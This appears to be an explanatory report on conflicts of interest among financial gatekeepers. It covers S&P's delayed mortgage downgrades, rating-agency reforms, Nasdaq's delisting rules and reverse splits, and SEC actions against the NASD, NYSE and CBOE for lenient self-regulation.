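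S&P also argued in court that some of its supposed victims, including Citibank and Bank of America, had created and sold the CDOs themselves (Lincoln Daily News, 2013). This is a good answer to the charge of defrauding those banks, but it does not explain the delay. S&P called its statements about its own integrity "puffery", meaning advertising talk that nobody should take literally. Judge David Carter let the case go ahead in July 2013 (Carrier Management, 2013). It never went to trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

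Under the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, S&P and its parent company paid $1.375 billion, half to the federal government and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. S&P also withdrew its claim that the government had sued in retaliation for its 2011 downgrade of the United States. The parent, McGraw Hill Financial (2015), stressed that the settlement contained no findings that it had violated the law. It also paid $125 million to settle with CalPERS, California's public pension fund. These settlements came eight years after the February meeting, and the threat of a penalty that far off may have little influence on an executive deciding whether to approve a downgrade.

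The evidence that business concerns slowed S&P's models is strong, since S&P acknowledged it and a manager wrote it down at the time. The February agenda suggests that business concerns also delayed the downgrades, but much of the other evidence for this is what colleagues remembered hearing. Even so, it is much better evidence that a conflict of interest delayed a verdict than anything in the Enron case.

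### When the downgrades came together

Late downgrades also tend to come all at once. At a U.S. Senate hearing in September 2007, one senator cited a federal count of more than 2,400 RMBS tranches downgraded since the start of June. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch over 6,300 RMBS and 1,900 CDOs, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a Senate investigations panel. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the panel's staff said the sudden mass downgrades were perhaps "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis".

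Investors who had relied on the ratings had to reprice thousands of bonds at once. A steady series of downgrades from February would have given them more time and stopped some of the CDOs from being sold, although homeowners would have defaulted whatever the agencies did.

The panel also blamed a shortage of staff. Moody's and S&P made record profits from 2004 to 2007 but did not assign enough people to test existing ratings. Understaffing is a less sinister explanation than executives blocking downgrades, but it also saved the agencies money.

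### Who chooses the rater

The most ambitious reform, proposed by Senator Al Franken, would have had a public board, instead of the bank, assign a rating agency to each new structured finance deal. The bank would still have paid the agency, but it could not have rewarded a lenient one with its next deal. The assigned agency would also have monitored the rating afterwards, so it could have downgraded early without losing the bank's business.

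If a board assigns the rating work, an agency that is sure of a share has less reason to do it well, and investors may treat the board's choice as a government endorsement. The board could favour agencies with better records, but it may take years to find out whether a mortgage rating was right. Assignment also would not remove every reason for delay, because all the agencies lose income when downgrades frighten investors away from the whole market.

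Congress put a compromise into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the crisis. Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the SEC had to study the idea and then set up the board unless it determined that another system would serve investors better. According to Orrick, the December 2012 study described three options: creating the board, strengthening an existing rule on sharing deal data, or paying agencies in some other way that rewarded accuracy. It recommended a roundtable to discuss them. SEC staff wanted more research before any decision, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012).

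The SEC held its roundtable in May 2013 and never created the board. Congress had made the board the default but set no deadline for the SEC to choose, so the SEC could put off creating it indefinitely without ever deciding against it.

### Data for agencies that nobody hired

Rule 17g-5, the rule on sharing deal data, took effect in 2010. A bank arranging a structured finance deal must post the information it gives its chosen agency on a password-protected website. Other recognised agencies can use it to publish unsolicited ratings, which no issuer has requested or paid for. To discourage agencies from viewing the data without rating deals, the SEC required any agency that looks at ten or more deals in a year to rate at least a tenth of them.

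Rule 17g-5 gives rating agencies data on deals they were not hired to rate. The idea resembles Egan-Jones's coverage of companies that S&P already rated, after which S&P's ratings followed risk more closely. But Egan-Jones had subscribers who paid for its opinion. An unhired agency earns nothing under the rule, and it may annoy a bank whose future deals it would like to rate. The rule has led to few unsolicited ratings.

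### Analysts who leave, and agencies that stay too long

An analyst who hopes to work for a client has a reason to delay bad news about it. Dodd-Frank therefore requires a look-back review when an analyst joins a company, or an underwriter, whose securities they helped rate in the previous year. The rating agency must check whether the conflict influenced the rating and revise it if necessary. Agencies must also report certain moves to the SEC, whose *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* has a category for these employment transition reports.

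A look-back review may uncover favours, and the prospect of a review may deter them. But it would have done little about S&P in 2007, where the alleged pressure came from executives who stayed at the firm. A review also begins only when someone leaves, and by then a delayed downgrade may already have done harm.

The European Union tried to limit how long an agency could keep a client. In 2011 the European Commission proposed requiring issuers in general to change agencies periodically. The law that passed in 2013 applies this requirement only to re-securitisations, which are securities made from other securitised debt, such as CDOs of mortgage bonds. An agency may rate new re-securitisations from the same originator for at most four years. It must then wait as long as the contract lasted, up to four years, before doing so again. Small agencies are exempt.

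Rotation gives an agency less reason to please a client, since it will lose the work anyway, but the incoming agency has to learn the deals from scratch. A four-year limit would also have been slow to take effect, as most of the conduct in the S&P settlement took place between 2004 and 2007. The rule has rarely applied because it covers re-securitisations. Investors largely abandoned these after the crisis, and EU law has banned most of them since 2019.

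In August 2014 the SEC adopted further rules on conflicts of interest, including a requirement that a rating come with an attestation that other business activities did not influence it. S&P had been making similar promises since 2004, so the attestation probably matters more for making a named person answerable than for its wording.

There is little evidence on how these reforms affected the timing of downgrades. In the best study of Dodd-Frank's overall effect, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) examined corporate bonds, to which most of the rules described here do not apply. They found that after the act passed, the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades were less informative to investors. The agencies seem to have protected themselves against the charge of being too generous without becoming better at spotting trouble. Researchers also found that the big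 three downgraded faster after Enron, but that change came before any of these reforms.

### Private ratings of private credit

Supervisors have continued to find problems. The SEC found that an agency had delayed downgrading several structured finance deals to give the issuers time to restructure them and avoid the downgrade, according to GlobalCapital's *SEC Cites Compliance Concerns At Credit Raters*. This delay closely resembles the one Moody's gave Enron's bankers to improve the merger terms. The SEC can examine an agency and punish it for breaking its own procedures, but it cannot correct the rating, because the law forbids it to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, according to Sidley's *US SEC Office of Credit Ratings Publishes Annual Staff Report on NRSROs* (2024).

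The main concern in 2025 and 2026 has been private credit, loans that investment funds and other non-bank lenders make directly to companies. American life insurers have bought a lot of it. Insurance regulators use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold against an investment, so a generous rating saves the insurer money. Many of these ratings come in private letters that only the borrower, its investors and the regulators see.

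The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators, reviewed 8,229 filings with private ratings in 2024, according to *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) by SFA, a securitisation trade group. That was 42% of all filings it reviewed, up from 25% the year before. Small and mid-sized agencies, including Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS, issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use.

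Secrecy removes the pressure that worked best in the earlier research. A competing agency cannot embarrass a slow one over a rating it has never seen, and bond traders cannot signal doubts about a loan that nobody trades. Investors in mortgage securities wanted high ratings to be accurate, but an insurer that wants to hold less capital may be content with a high rating whether or not it is accurate. Making investors pay for ratings would therefore not necessarily help.

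The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reports on research that concluded private-credit ratings systematically understate risk. KBRA had responded to similar criticism in 2025 by saying that it uses the same staff and methods for private and public ratings. Its private structured finance ratings also scored higher on its own stability measure, at 97.7% against 96% for public ratings. But a rating can be stable because the borrower is sound or because the agency is slow to downgrade, and this measure cannot distinguish the two.

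Egan-Jones made its name by downgrading companies before the big agencies did. In March 2026 the SEC questioned whether it had the money and management to produce ratings "with integrity" for government debt and asset-backed securities, which it had been banned from rating more than a decade earlier. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reports that the SEC was to decide by 12 August. Afterwards Egan-Jones published a response outlining its "path to registration", which implies that it had not won approval. An agency that is paid differently may have a reason to act quickly but still lack the staff to rate accurately.

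The NAIC has gone further than the SEC can. Since January 2026, its analysts have been able to challenge a rating that differs from their own assessment by three notches or more, and ultimately to set it aside when calculating an insurer's capital. The insurer may then have to hold more capital even if the rating agency keeps its rating. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* that in September the NAIC was pursuing further checks on ratings and valuations.

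## Stock exchanges: when a failing company is delisted

A rating agency that downgrades a borrower late can say it was still weighing the evidence. Stock exchanges can't use this excuse as easily, because some of their thresholds are numbers that anyone can check. Nasdaq, one of the two largest American exchanges, requires its companies to keep their share price at a dollar or more. Yet until January 2025, its rules allowed a company's shares to keep trading below that price for about nineteen months.

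Delisting means removing a company's shares from an exchange. Some companies leave by choice, for example after a merger, but an exchange can also force them out. According to *Delisting in the United States*, forced delisting depends mainly on the exchange's rules, but also on the SEC's. Shareholders still own their shares afterwards and can sell them over the counter, through dealers outside the exchange. In the early 2000s, most companies that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) forced out ended up on the Pink Sheets, a system for dealers' price quotes that had no listing standards.

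### What the exchange and the shareholders lose

An exchange that delists a company loses the company's listing fees and the fees from trading in its shares. After share prices had collapsed, Treasury & Risk (2001) reported that exchanges did not want to force companies out but had reputations to protect. White, of New York University, told the magazine that the temptation to cut corners was "always there", but guessed that the exchanges would resist it because the SEC and Congress were watching.

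*Down and Out in the Stock Market* (Macey, O'Hara and Pompilio, 2003 working paper, published in a journal in 2008) followed 55 companies that the NYSE forced out in 2002 and that moved to the Pink Sheets. On their first day there, trading averaged more than two million shares per company. The paper concluded that exchanges give up substantial revenue when they expel the largest companies. But the shares were so cheap that a day's trading was worth little more than half a million dollars on average, and rarely traded shares may cost an exchange more than they bring in.

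A failing company also has little power to threaten an exchange, because a company that fails one exchange's minimum standards usually fails the others' too. Of the 63 companies the NYSE forced out in 2002, only six moved to another exchange. By contrast, General Motors and Dow Jones once got the NYSE to abandon its ban on shares with unequal votes by threatening to move to Nasdaq. The banks that disliked S&P's mortgage models also had much better alternatives than a failing company does.

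An exchange may be more tempted to list weak companies than to keep them listed. *Nasdaq to pay $8 mln to settle US SEC charges over microcap* (Prentice, Heavey and Jackson, 2026) reported that the SEC charged Nasdaq with not following its own rule when it reviewed more than 50 applications from small companies. Nasdaq admitted no wrongdoing and said the dispute was about how much discretion the rule gave it.

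Shareholders lose a lot. In the 2002 sample, the average share closed at 95 cents on its last day on the NYSE and at 48 cents on its first day on the Pink Sheets. Some of that fall probably happened because investors concluded that the company's prospects were worse than they had thought. The spread, the gap between what a buyer pays and a seller receives, averaged about 6% of the share price over the last 60 days on the exchange and 17% over the first 60 days off it. With a 17% spread, someone who bought $1,000 of shares and sold them at once would lose about $160. Day-to-day price swings also more than doubled.

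### The one-dollar rule, counted in days

The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Order Granting Approval* (2025) describes both the old procedure and the current one. A company fails the test when its shares have closed below a dollar for 30 business days in a row. Nasdaq then notifies the company, which has 180 calendar days to recover, normally by having its shares close at a dollar or more for ten business days in a row. A company on the Capital Market, Nasdaq's tier for smaller firms, can get a second 180 days if it meets most of the standards for a new listing and tells Nasdaq that it intends to bring its share price back up to the minimum.

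When the time runs out, Nasdaq's staff issue a delisting determination, which is the verdict. The company can appeal to a hearings panel, which may give it up to 180 more days from the date of the determination. Until 2025, an appeal also stayed the suspension, so the shares kept trading until the panel ruled.

The table covers a hypothetical company on the Capital Market whose shares first close below a dollar on day 1 and never recover. The company appeals and gets every extension available. Thirty business days take about 40 calendar days.

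| Rule | 30 business days complete | Delisting determination | Latest end of trading on Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until January 2025 | day 40 | day 400 | day 580 |
| Since January 2025 | day 40 | day 400 | day 400 |
| Since January 2025, if the company did a reverse split in the past year | day 40 | day 40 | day 220 |

Under the old rule, an investor could have bought the shares on Nasdaq on day 579, almost 18 months after the company had failed the test. In January 2025 the SEC approved Nasdaq's proposal to end the stay for companies that had already used both grace periods. Such a company's shares now move to the over-the-counter market on about day 400, while it appeals. The panel can still give the company until day 580 to recover, and can readmit it if it does.

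Suspending the shares during the appeal is an interim measure that protects new buyers on Nasdaq without deciding the appeal. Few of the people who wrote to the SEC objected to it. It does not shorten the 360 days between the evidence and the verdict, because Nasdaq kept both grace periods.

The SEC's order gives no count of the companies the change would affect. The number of stocks trading below a dollar varies greatly with the market. Macey and colleagues cite a press report that as many as 10% of Nasdaq's stocks failed the test after the dot-com bubble burst, and suggest that this may be partly why Nasdaq was reluctant to delist them.

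### Reverse splits and other ways to restart the count

A reverse split merges several old shares into one new one, which raises a company's share price without making the company more valuable. If a company has 20 million shares at 40 cents each, a one-for-four reverse split leaves it with 5 million shares at $1.60, and the company is still worth $8 million.

Suppose the company in the table does this on day 380. Two weeks later it complies with the rule again, and its count returns to zero. On day 500 its price falls below a dollar again. Under the old rule it would start the process over and could trade on Nasdaq until about day 1,080, nearly three years after its price first fell below a dollar.

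Nasdaq had tried to stop this in 2020 by denying grace periods to companies whose reverse splits over two years had a combined ratio of 250 to one or more. But a company could do three one-for-four splits and reach only 64 to one. Nasdaq kept seeing repeated splits, often by companies that were also issuing new shares and diluting existing shareholders.

The second change of January 2025 was therefore stricter. A company whose shares trade below a dollar for 30 business days within a year of any reverse split now gets no grace period. In the example, Nasdaq would issue its delisting determination on about day 540. The company could still appeal, which in this case would still suspend the delisting, so trading could continue until about day 720.

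Companies can respond by doing larger reverse splits less often. A one-for-forty split would lift the price from 40 cents to $16, which would then have to fall by about 94% within a year to drop below $1 again. The law firm Thompson Hine warned the SEC that the rule would push companies towards very large ratios. Nasdaq replied that a company with temporary problems could and should choose a ratio high enough to last a year. The size of a reverse split is limited because it reduces the number of shares in public hands, for which Nasdaq also sets a minimum. A company that falls below that minimum by using a reverse split to fix its share price gets no extra time to comply.

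A reverse split also has drawbacks. Earlier research that Macey and colleagues cite found that reverse splits by Nasdaq companies came with a share price drop of more than 9%. Popmail, an internet company, did a ten-for-one reverse split in October 2000, and Nasdaq still delisted it the following January.

Nasdaq's test has another gap because the 30 days must be consecutive. If a share closes at 80 cents for 29 days and at $1.00 on the thirtieth, the company has not failed the test, and the count starts again. The NYSE instead uses the average closing price over 30 trading days, which in this case would be just under 81 cents, so the company would fail. On Nasdaq, someone who wanted to keep a small company listed might need to push up its share price on only one day in 30, which may not take much money when few people trade the shares.

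### A threshold based on market value

Share price is a poor measure of a company's condition. A company with a billion shares at 90 cents is worth $900 million and fails the one-dollar test, while a company with a million shares at $2 is worth $2 million and passes. Macey and colleagues called the rule "particularly pointless" for this reason.

In 2026 Nasdaq proposed an additional threshold that would delist any company whose listed shares were worth less than $5 million in total for 30 business days in a row. A reverse split wouldn't raise that total, although selling new shares could, if the company found buyers. A 2025 Nasdaq proposal had included a narrower measure for companies that were worth less than $5 million and already failing another standard, but Nasdaq withdrew that part, according to a later SEC order.

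The 2026 rule would allow no grace period and no stay. On the timetable above, the verdict and the end of trading would both come at about day 40. Under the first version of the proposal, the hearings panel could reverse a delisting only if Nasdaq's staff had made a factual error. After objections, Nasdaq (2026) amended the proposal in June to let the panel also give a company up to 180 days to show that it met the standards for a new listing, which are higher than those for staying listed. The company's shares would generally trade over the counter in the meantime.

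Nasdaq proposed all these changes itself, which does not fit well with the idea that an exchange tries to keep every fee. But companies this small probably bring in little revenue, and Nasdaq says that dealers find it hard to run an orderly market in their shares. Nasdaq was also under outside pressure, since Virtu Financial, a large trading firm, had petitioned the SEC over exchange listings of penny stocks three weeks before Nasdaq filed its earlier proposal in August 2024. We can't infer from this how quickly Nasdaq would expel a failing company whose shares people still traded heavily.

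SEC staff approved the $5 million rule on 22 July 2026, but it did not take effect. Goodwin's *SEC Stay Puts Nasdaq's New $5 Million MVLS Listing Standard on Hold* (2026) explains that, with a few exceptions, filing notice of intent to seek review by the full Commission automatically suspends this kind of staff approval. Those who filed included the Small Public Company Coalition and Cemtrex, whose shares were already worth less than $5 million. A company that the rule might have delisted could therefore help block it before submitting any arguments.

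The SEC's letter of 29 July set no end date for the automatic stay. The approval "is stayed until the Commission orders otherwise", according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Stays Controversial Nasdaq $5 Million Listing Rule Pending Review*. By early December the Commission had announced no decision, and the rule, which bars automatic stays, had been on hold for more than four months.

A company that doesn't get a stay from the exchange can try to get one from a court. Law360's *Nasdaq Sued Over Delisting Of Social Media Co* describes a company that asked a Delaware court to put its shares back on Nasdaq while it fought the delisting.

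### How evenly the NYSE applied its standards

A fixed grace period at least delays every verdict by the same amount, and investors can read about it in advance. Discretion is harder to check. To see how the NYSE used it, Macey and colleagues took the 40 companies in their 2002 sample that the exchange had expelled at least partly for a low share price, and counted the trading days each had spent in violation before its last day on the exchange. For 20 companies that the NYSE expelled over bankruptcy, they counted from the bankruptcy filing.

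| Company | Standard it failed | Trading days before it left the NYSE |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual Risk Management | Share price | 1 |
| Acceptance Insurance | Share price | 10 |
| Bethlehem Steel | Share price | 154 |
| Asia Pacific Wire & Cable | Share price | more than 215 |
| Global Crossing | Bankruptcy | 1 |
| Enron | Bankruptcy | 30 |
| Owens Corning | Bankruptcy | more than two years |

The bankrupt companies stayed listed for an average of 131 trading days, about six months. Four of the 20 never went bankrupt, and the NYSE delisted them after they announced that they might.

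Part of this variation came from the rules. The NYSE gave a company six months to recover if its only problem was a low share price, but 27 of the 40 had also fallen below the minimum total market value and had no right to that time. That could explain why some left within days, but not why Bethlehem Steel and Asia Pacific both stayed for more than six months. The written rule on bankruptcy stated only that the NYSE might consider delisting a company that filed for it, so the exchange could wait two years to delist Owens Corning without breaking the rule.

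If the NYSE delayed delistings to keep its fees, it should have kept large, heavily traded companies longest. The study found no significant difference between large companies, which spent an average of 49 days in violation of the price rule, and the others, which spent about 48. The test is weak because the sample had only nine large companies, but it does not support the idea that fees caused the delays. The study suggested that the exchange was simply ambivalent about enforcing its own standards.

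The sample also leaves out every company that broke a standard and then recovered, so it can't show how often the NYSE was right to wait. It does show that the exchange's delays were uneven. The 2008 article kept the finding that delisting times varied considerably, and argued that the process needed to change as exchanges became profit-seeking companies.

### The case for grace periods

The best reason to wait is that a fall in share price may be temporary. Biotechnology companies spend years raising money before they have anything to sell, and their share prices are volatile in the meantime. Nortel, a Canadian maker of telecoms equipment, was trading at 64 cents in April 2003 when it announced a reverse split to avoid delisting, and it was still listed when Macey and colleagues wrote. If an exchange delists such a company during a few bad months, its shareholders suffer the losses described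 above and the company finds it harder to raise money. The Oxford Law Blogs (2024) call delisting "a harsh sanction and typically unnecessary", since the SEC has other ways to enforce the law.

A strict numerical trigger may also encourage short sellers, who profit when a share falls, to push a company below the threshold and profit again when delisting lowers the price further. Nasdaq answered that manipulation is already illegal, that exchanges have long had other thresholds based on price, and that the objectors had offered no evidence of such attacks. Its supporters added that manipulators also like to push up tiny companies' shares, and have more time to do it when those companies stay listed longer.

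The value of a grace period depends on how many companies recover, and people disagree about that. According to Pryor Cashman's *Nasdaq's $5 Million Market Value of Listed Securities Requirement for Continued Listing*, the SEC noted that most companies below $5 million in market value for 30 days were still below it 180 days later. A six-month grace period would therefore help a minority while the rest kept trading below the standard. Glaser Weil's *Nasdaq's New $5 Million MVLS Rule Stayed Pending Full Commission Review* reports more than 40 comment letters on the rule and mentions competing studies of recovery. Many of the letters came from interested parties. Law firms and small listed companies opposed the rule, and its supporters included OTC Markets Group, which runs the market where many delisted shares end up.

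Even when the fall is temporary, the interests of shareholders and potential buyers conflict. Shareholders want to be able to sell easily. Buyers may assume that a company listed on Nasdaq meets Nasdaq's standards, which is false during a grace period. In a 1975 case, the SEC decided that "primary emphasis must be placed on the interests of prospective future investors", and Nasdaq relied on that decision in 2026.

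Macey and colleagues proposed that the exchange add a letter, perhaps an X, to the trading symbol of a company that no longer met the standards, and keep trading its shares if a dealer was willing to make a market in them. This would warn new buyers and still let existing owners sell on the exchange. The exchange would still delist companies that had committed fraud. Since the exchange would keep earning fees from the trading, it would have less reason to delay the warning than it has to delay a delisting.

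## Stock exchanges: separating the regulator from the business

An exchange that delists a failing company is judging a customer. It must also police the brokers and dealers who trade on it, and for most of the twentieth century those firms owned the big American exchanges and dominated their boards. In 1996, 2005 and 2013, the SEC found that a market had been too lenient with its own traders. Each time, the reforms made the staff who enforced the rules more independent of the people who ran the business.

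### Private rules with the SEC behind them

American stock exchanges are self-regulatory organisations, private bodies that write and enforce rules for their own members under a government regulator. The arrangement dates from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. In 1938 Congress extended it to dealers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) a year later. These bodies can inspect, fine or expel a member firm. Exchanges also have legal protections when they act as regulators, as The Japan Times reported in *SEC fines Chicago exchange for regulatory lapses* (2013). Investors therefore usually can't sue an exchange for failing to police a broker.

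The SEC keeps several powers for itself. It reviews rule changes, which is why Nasdaq needed its approval to shorten the delisting process. It hears members' appeals against penalties. It can also bring its own case against a member firm without waiting for the exchange, which makes it a backstop when the exchange does not decide.

Finally, the SEC can punish an exchange that fails as a regulator. The law requires an exchange to enforce securities law and its own rules unless it has a "reasonable justification or excuse." It has no excuse if it knew, or should have known, that its monitoring was materially inadequate given the resources it could reasonably have used. Before 1975, the SEC could do little to a negligent exchange except change its rules or end its registration, and it rarely did either. That year, Congress gave the SEC milder sanctions, which it has used more often.

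### The NASD and the missing eighths

In the early 1990s the NASD both owned Nasdaq and regulated the firms that traded there. Many of these firms were market makers, dealers who quote one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it. They could quote most shares in eighths of a dollar. But in its 1996 report on the NASD, the SEC described an unwritten convention under which dealers used only quarters for any stock where their own two prices were at least 75 cents apart.

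This kept the gap between the best buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap had been an eighth of a dollar. Before May 1994, dealers quoted prices this way for about 78% of the American stocks in Nasdaq's main tier priced above $10.

The NASD's Trading Committee discussed the convention on 27 June 1990. One member called it an "ethic", and two others said that a dealer who narrowed the gap could expect people to telephone and ask why. The committee left the matter to a traders' trade association. In June 1992 a senior executive sent the NASD's management a memo describing the convention and the pressure on dealers who broke it. The executive recommended protecting those dealers from harassment, but the NASD still did not investigate.

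In May 1994 newspapers reported a study by two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, who had noticed how rarely odd eighths appeared in Nasdaq quotes and suggested that the dealers were tacitly colluding. The NASD denied this and sponsored research to discredit the two economists. One of its contracts with an outside economist let it block publication by paying $1,000. The SEC opened a formal inquiry that autumn and published its findings in August 1996, more than six years after the committee meeting. The NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings.

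The NASD's incentives were mixed. Wide gaps hurt Nasdaq's business because the NYSE was using them to lure companies away, and NASD executives did urge dealers to narrow them. But the dealers made their money from the gaps, and they dominated the committees that ran the NASD. An investigation would have threatened their income and drawn attention to a problem the NYSE was already advertising. The SEC concluded that the NASD had treated the gaps as a matter of competition with the NYSE when it should have been protecting investors.

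The NASD could act quickly when its dealers wanted it to, so caution alone does not explain its slowness in disciplining them. Many dealers disliked firms that heavily used the Small Order Execution System, which filled small orders automatically at the dealers' quoted prices. The NASD listed a special telephone number for reporting violations of that system's rules and sent examiners on sweeps of the firms. When the same firms filed several thousand complaints in 1994 that dealers had refused to honour their quotes, an NASD committee excluded most of the complaints from possible discipline. From 1991 to 1994 the NASD brought only six formal cases over unhonoured quotes against firms that also belonged to the NYSE, a group that included the largest firms. In 1995, with the SEC investigating, it brought 13.

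### A subsidiary for regulation

By the time the SEC reported, the NASD had begun to reorganise on the advice of a committee led by the former senator Warren Rudman. The NASD put regulation into one subsidiary, NASD Regulation, and the Nasdaq market into another. People from outside the industry received a majority of seats on the parent's board and half the seats on each subsidiary's board.

The settlement with the SEC went further. NASD staff no longer needed permission from a committee of industry members to bring a disciplinary case. This was probably the most important change, because a firm's colleagues and competitors had been able to stop a case before it began. Legally trained hearing officers would now preside over hearings, though industry members kept a majority on each panel. The NASD also committed to spend an additional $100 million on surveillance and enforcement over about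 five years, but it could ask the SEC to modify that commitment.

A complaint that a dealer had refused to honour a quote could take months to resolve, and a trader who won still didn't get the trade. The NASD also agreed to handle these complaints during the trading day, so that a valid one could end with the dealer trading at its quoted price.

The SEC did not expect new directors alone to correct Nasdaq's prices. It was also working on rules that would make dealers display customers' orders that offered a better price. These rules would weaken the convention regardless of who sat on the NASD's board.

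### The NYSE and its floor specialists

On the floor of the NYSE, a firm called a specialist ran the trading in each stock. It had to match customers' orders where it could, and trade for itself only when the market needed it. If a seller and a buyer would both accept $20.02, a dishonest specialist could buy from the seller at $20.00, sell to the buyer at $20.04 and keep four cents a share.

The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005), a settlement order, describes this practice and a related one, in which the specialist took one side of a match for itself and left the other customer with a worse price. Between 1999 and 2003 the two practices cost customers more than $158 million, and all seven specialist firms on the floor took part.

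The exchange's monitoring software missed most of the misconduct because of how staff had configured it. The software flagged a trade only if the customer's order had been on the specialist's screen for 90 seconds, later cut to 60. The gap between the specialist's quoted prices also had to be at least 6.25 cents, and the NYSE kept that minimum for nearly a year and a half after shares began trading in single cents. Analysts generally reviewed alerts from one randomly chosen day per firm each month. In 1996 the NYSE's internal auditors recommended collecting a full week of alerts before choosing a day to review. The surveillance department agreed that year but didn't make the change until June 2002.

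Even so, the software produced close to 4,000 alerts from 1999 to 2002. Analysts referred about 200 for investigation. The NYSE issued six letters of admonition and 24 fines totaling about $17,500, or roughly a dollar for every $9,000 customers lost. It referred none of these cases for formal discipline. When one firm explained most of 28 violations as clerical errors, investigators accepted the explanation without interviewing the specialist, although trading ahead of a customer took several more keystrokes than matching two orders properly.

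In April 1999 alone, the software generated hundreds of alerts about two firms. The NYSE first studied the whole floor in December 2002, three years and eight months later, after the discovery of one specialist's misconduct prompted it to do so. The NYSE and the SEC settled with the seven firms in 2004.

The SEC named no motive in its order and did not estimate what the NYSE gained. Specialists were members of the exchange and benefited from leniency, but much of the record looks like ordinary neglect. Investigators thought the analysts had already worked out how widespread the violations were, and some didn't know how the specialists' screens worked. A few details are more suspicious. On at least two occasions, the staff stopped reviewing a firm's alerts for a while after disciplining it. The staff also nearly always cited a rule that did not require proof of intent, which let them avoid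 a formal case. The NYSE's record is weaker evidence of a conflict of interest than the NASD's.

### Independent directors, a protected budget and a paid auditor

By the time of the 2005 order, the NYSE had rebuilt its board. Every director except the chief executive had to be independent of management, and all had to be independent of the member firms and the listed companies. A new chief regulatory officer reported to the board instead of to senior managers. A board committee took over decisions about the regulatory staff's budget, pay and size, so an executive who wanted fewer investigations could not cut the money for them.

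The SEC did not fine the NYSE, partly because the exchange agreed to set aside $20 million for an outside auditor to examine its policing every two years. The NYSE hired and paid the auditor, but SEC staff could object to its choice. The auditor had to send its reports to the SEC as well as to the board, and the NYSE could not withhold documents about the audits from the SEC by claiming legal privilege. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims was the auditor from 2005 to 2013 and also gave the exchange frequent interim reports.

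The NYSE also installed software that blocked a specialist's own trade if a customer's order could take its place, so nobody had to reach a verdict on the violations it prevented. The specialist could override the block only by entering an approved exemption.

### FINRA, and regulation by contract

In July 2007 the NASD merged with the parts of the NYSE that regulated and disciplined member firms. The merger created the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees nearly all American brokerage firms that deal with the public. The NASD had by then given up control of Nasdaq, so FINRA owned no stock exchange that might lose listings to a competitor. It still relied on fees from the firms it regulated.

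Exchanges are still responsible for policing trading on their own markets, but many pay FINRA to do much of the work. Under an ordinary services contract, the exchange keeps the legal responsibility and can take the work back. FINRA took over surveillance of the NYSE's markets in 2010, and the NYSE brought much of it back in-house in 2016. FINRA can therefore lose a client, as a rating agency can, although an exchange has few other regulators to choose from. The SEC can also approve a plan that transfers the legal responsibility to FINRA for firms that are members of both FINRA and the exchange.

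### Chicago, 2009 to 2013

In February 2009, the Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE), which had its own Regulatory Services Division, received a complaint about short selling in a customer's account at a member firm. A short seller sells shares it doesn't own. Under SEC rules at the time, the seller's firm generally had three days to deliver the shares. If it missed that deadline, it had to buy or borrow them by the start of trading the next day.

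According to the SEC (2013), CBOE's investigators had no formal training in these rules and did not know how to tell whether a delivery had failed. SEC Actions' *SEC Fines CBOE $6 Million for Regulatory Failures*, a lawyer's summary of the order, adds that the main investigator responsible for monitoring the rule from the third quarter of 2009 had only "briefly perused" it. SEC staff told CBOE that a customer could not break the rule. CBOE's staff concentrated on the customer anyway, wrongly concluded that no deliveries had failed, and closed the case later that year. In January 2010 CBOE identified 75 suspicious results at a member firm, but it closed that file too, even though the firm's reply revealed a failed delivery in every stock concerned.

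By then the SEC had begun its own investigation of the firm in the February complaint. The Japan Times identifies the firm as optionsXpress, a unit of the broker Charles Schwab. CBOE failed to give the SEC information it asked for and helped the firm write its defence, even editing the draft. Some of CBOE's edits were inaccurate and misleading. SEC staff found out only when they asked for documents and received the drafts. The SEC charged the firm in April 2012, more than three years after the original complaint, and an administrative judge ruled against the firm in June 2013. Four days later CBOE agreed to pay $6 million, the first penalty the SEC had imposed on an exchange for failing as a regulator.

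Poor training, which saved the exchange money, could explain why CBOE closed the files, but not why a regulator would edit a suspect's defence. The SEC concluded that CBOE had put the firm's interests ahead of its duty, but did not estimate what CBOE gained. CBOE neither admitted nor denied the findings. CBOE (2013) said that it had worked proactively with the SEC and had started its own exhaustive review.

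CBOE hired a chief compliance officer and two deputy chief regulatory officers, increased its regulatory budget and made training compulsory. It also promised to protect the independence of its regulatory staff, according to FindKnowDo's *CBOE Charged for Regulatory Failures (with Barrentine Comment)*. The NASD had made almost the same promise in 1996. More substantially, CBOE would now require all firms trading on its stock exchange to belong to FINRA, which gave those that weren't already members a second regulator (SEC, 2014).

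### What separation leaves in place

All three bodies failed again after the SEC had told them to improve, although the later misconduct was not always of the same kind.

| Body | Earlier SEC action | What the body had to do | Later SEC action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOE | 1989 | Strengthen surveillance and address conflicts of interest | $6 million penalty, 2013 |
| NASD | 1996 | Give outsiders more power and protect regulatory staff from commercial pressure | Second critical report on its oversight of Nasdaq, 2005 |
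| NYSE | 1999 | Watch floor traders continuously and investigate thoroughly | Order over the specialists, 2005 |

The table shows that an exchange could accept the SEC's instructions and still fail to police its members properly. It can't show how many failures the reforms prevented, because the SEC doesn't issue orders about cases that an exchange handled well.

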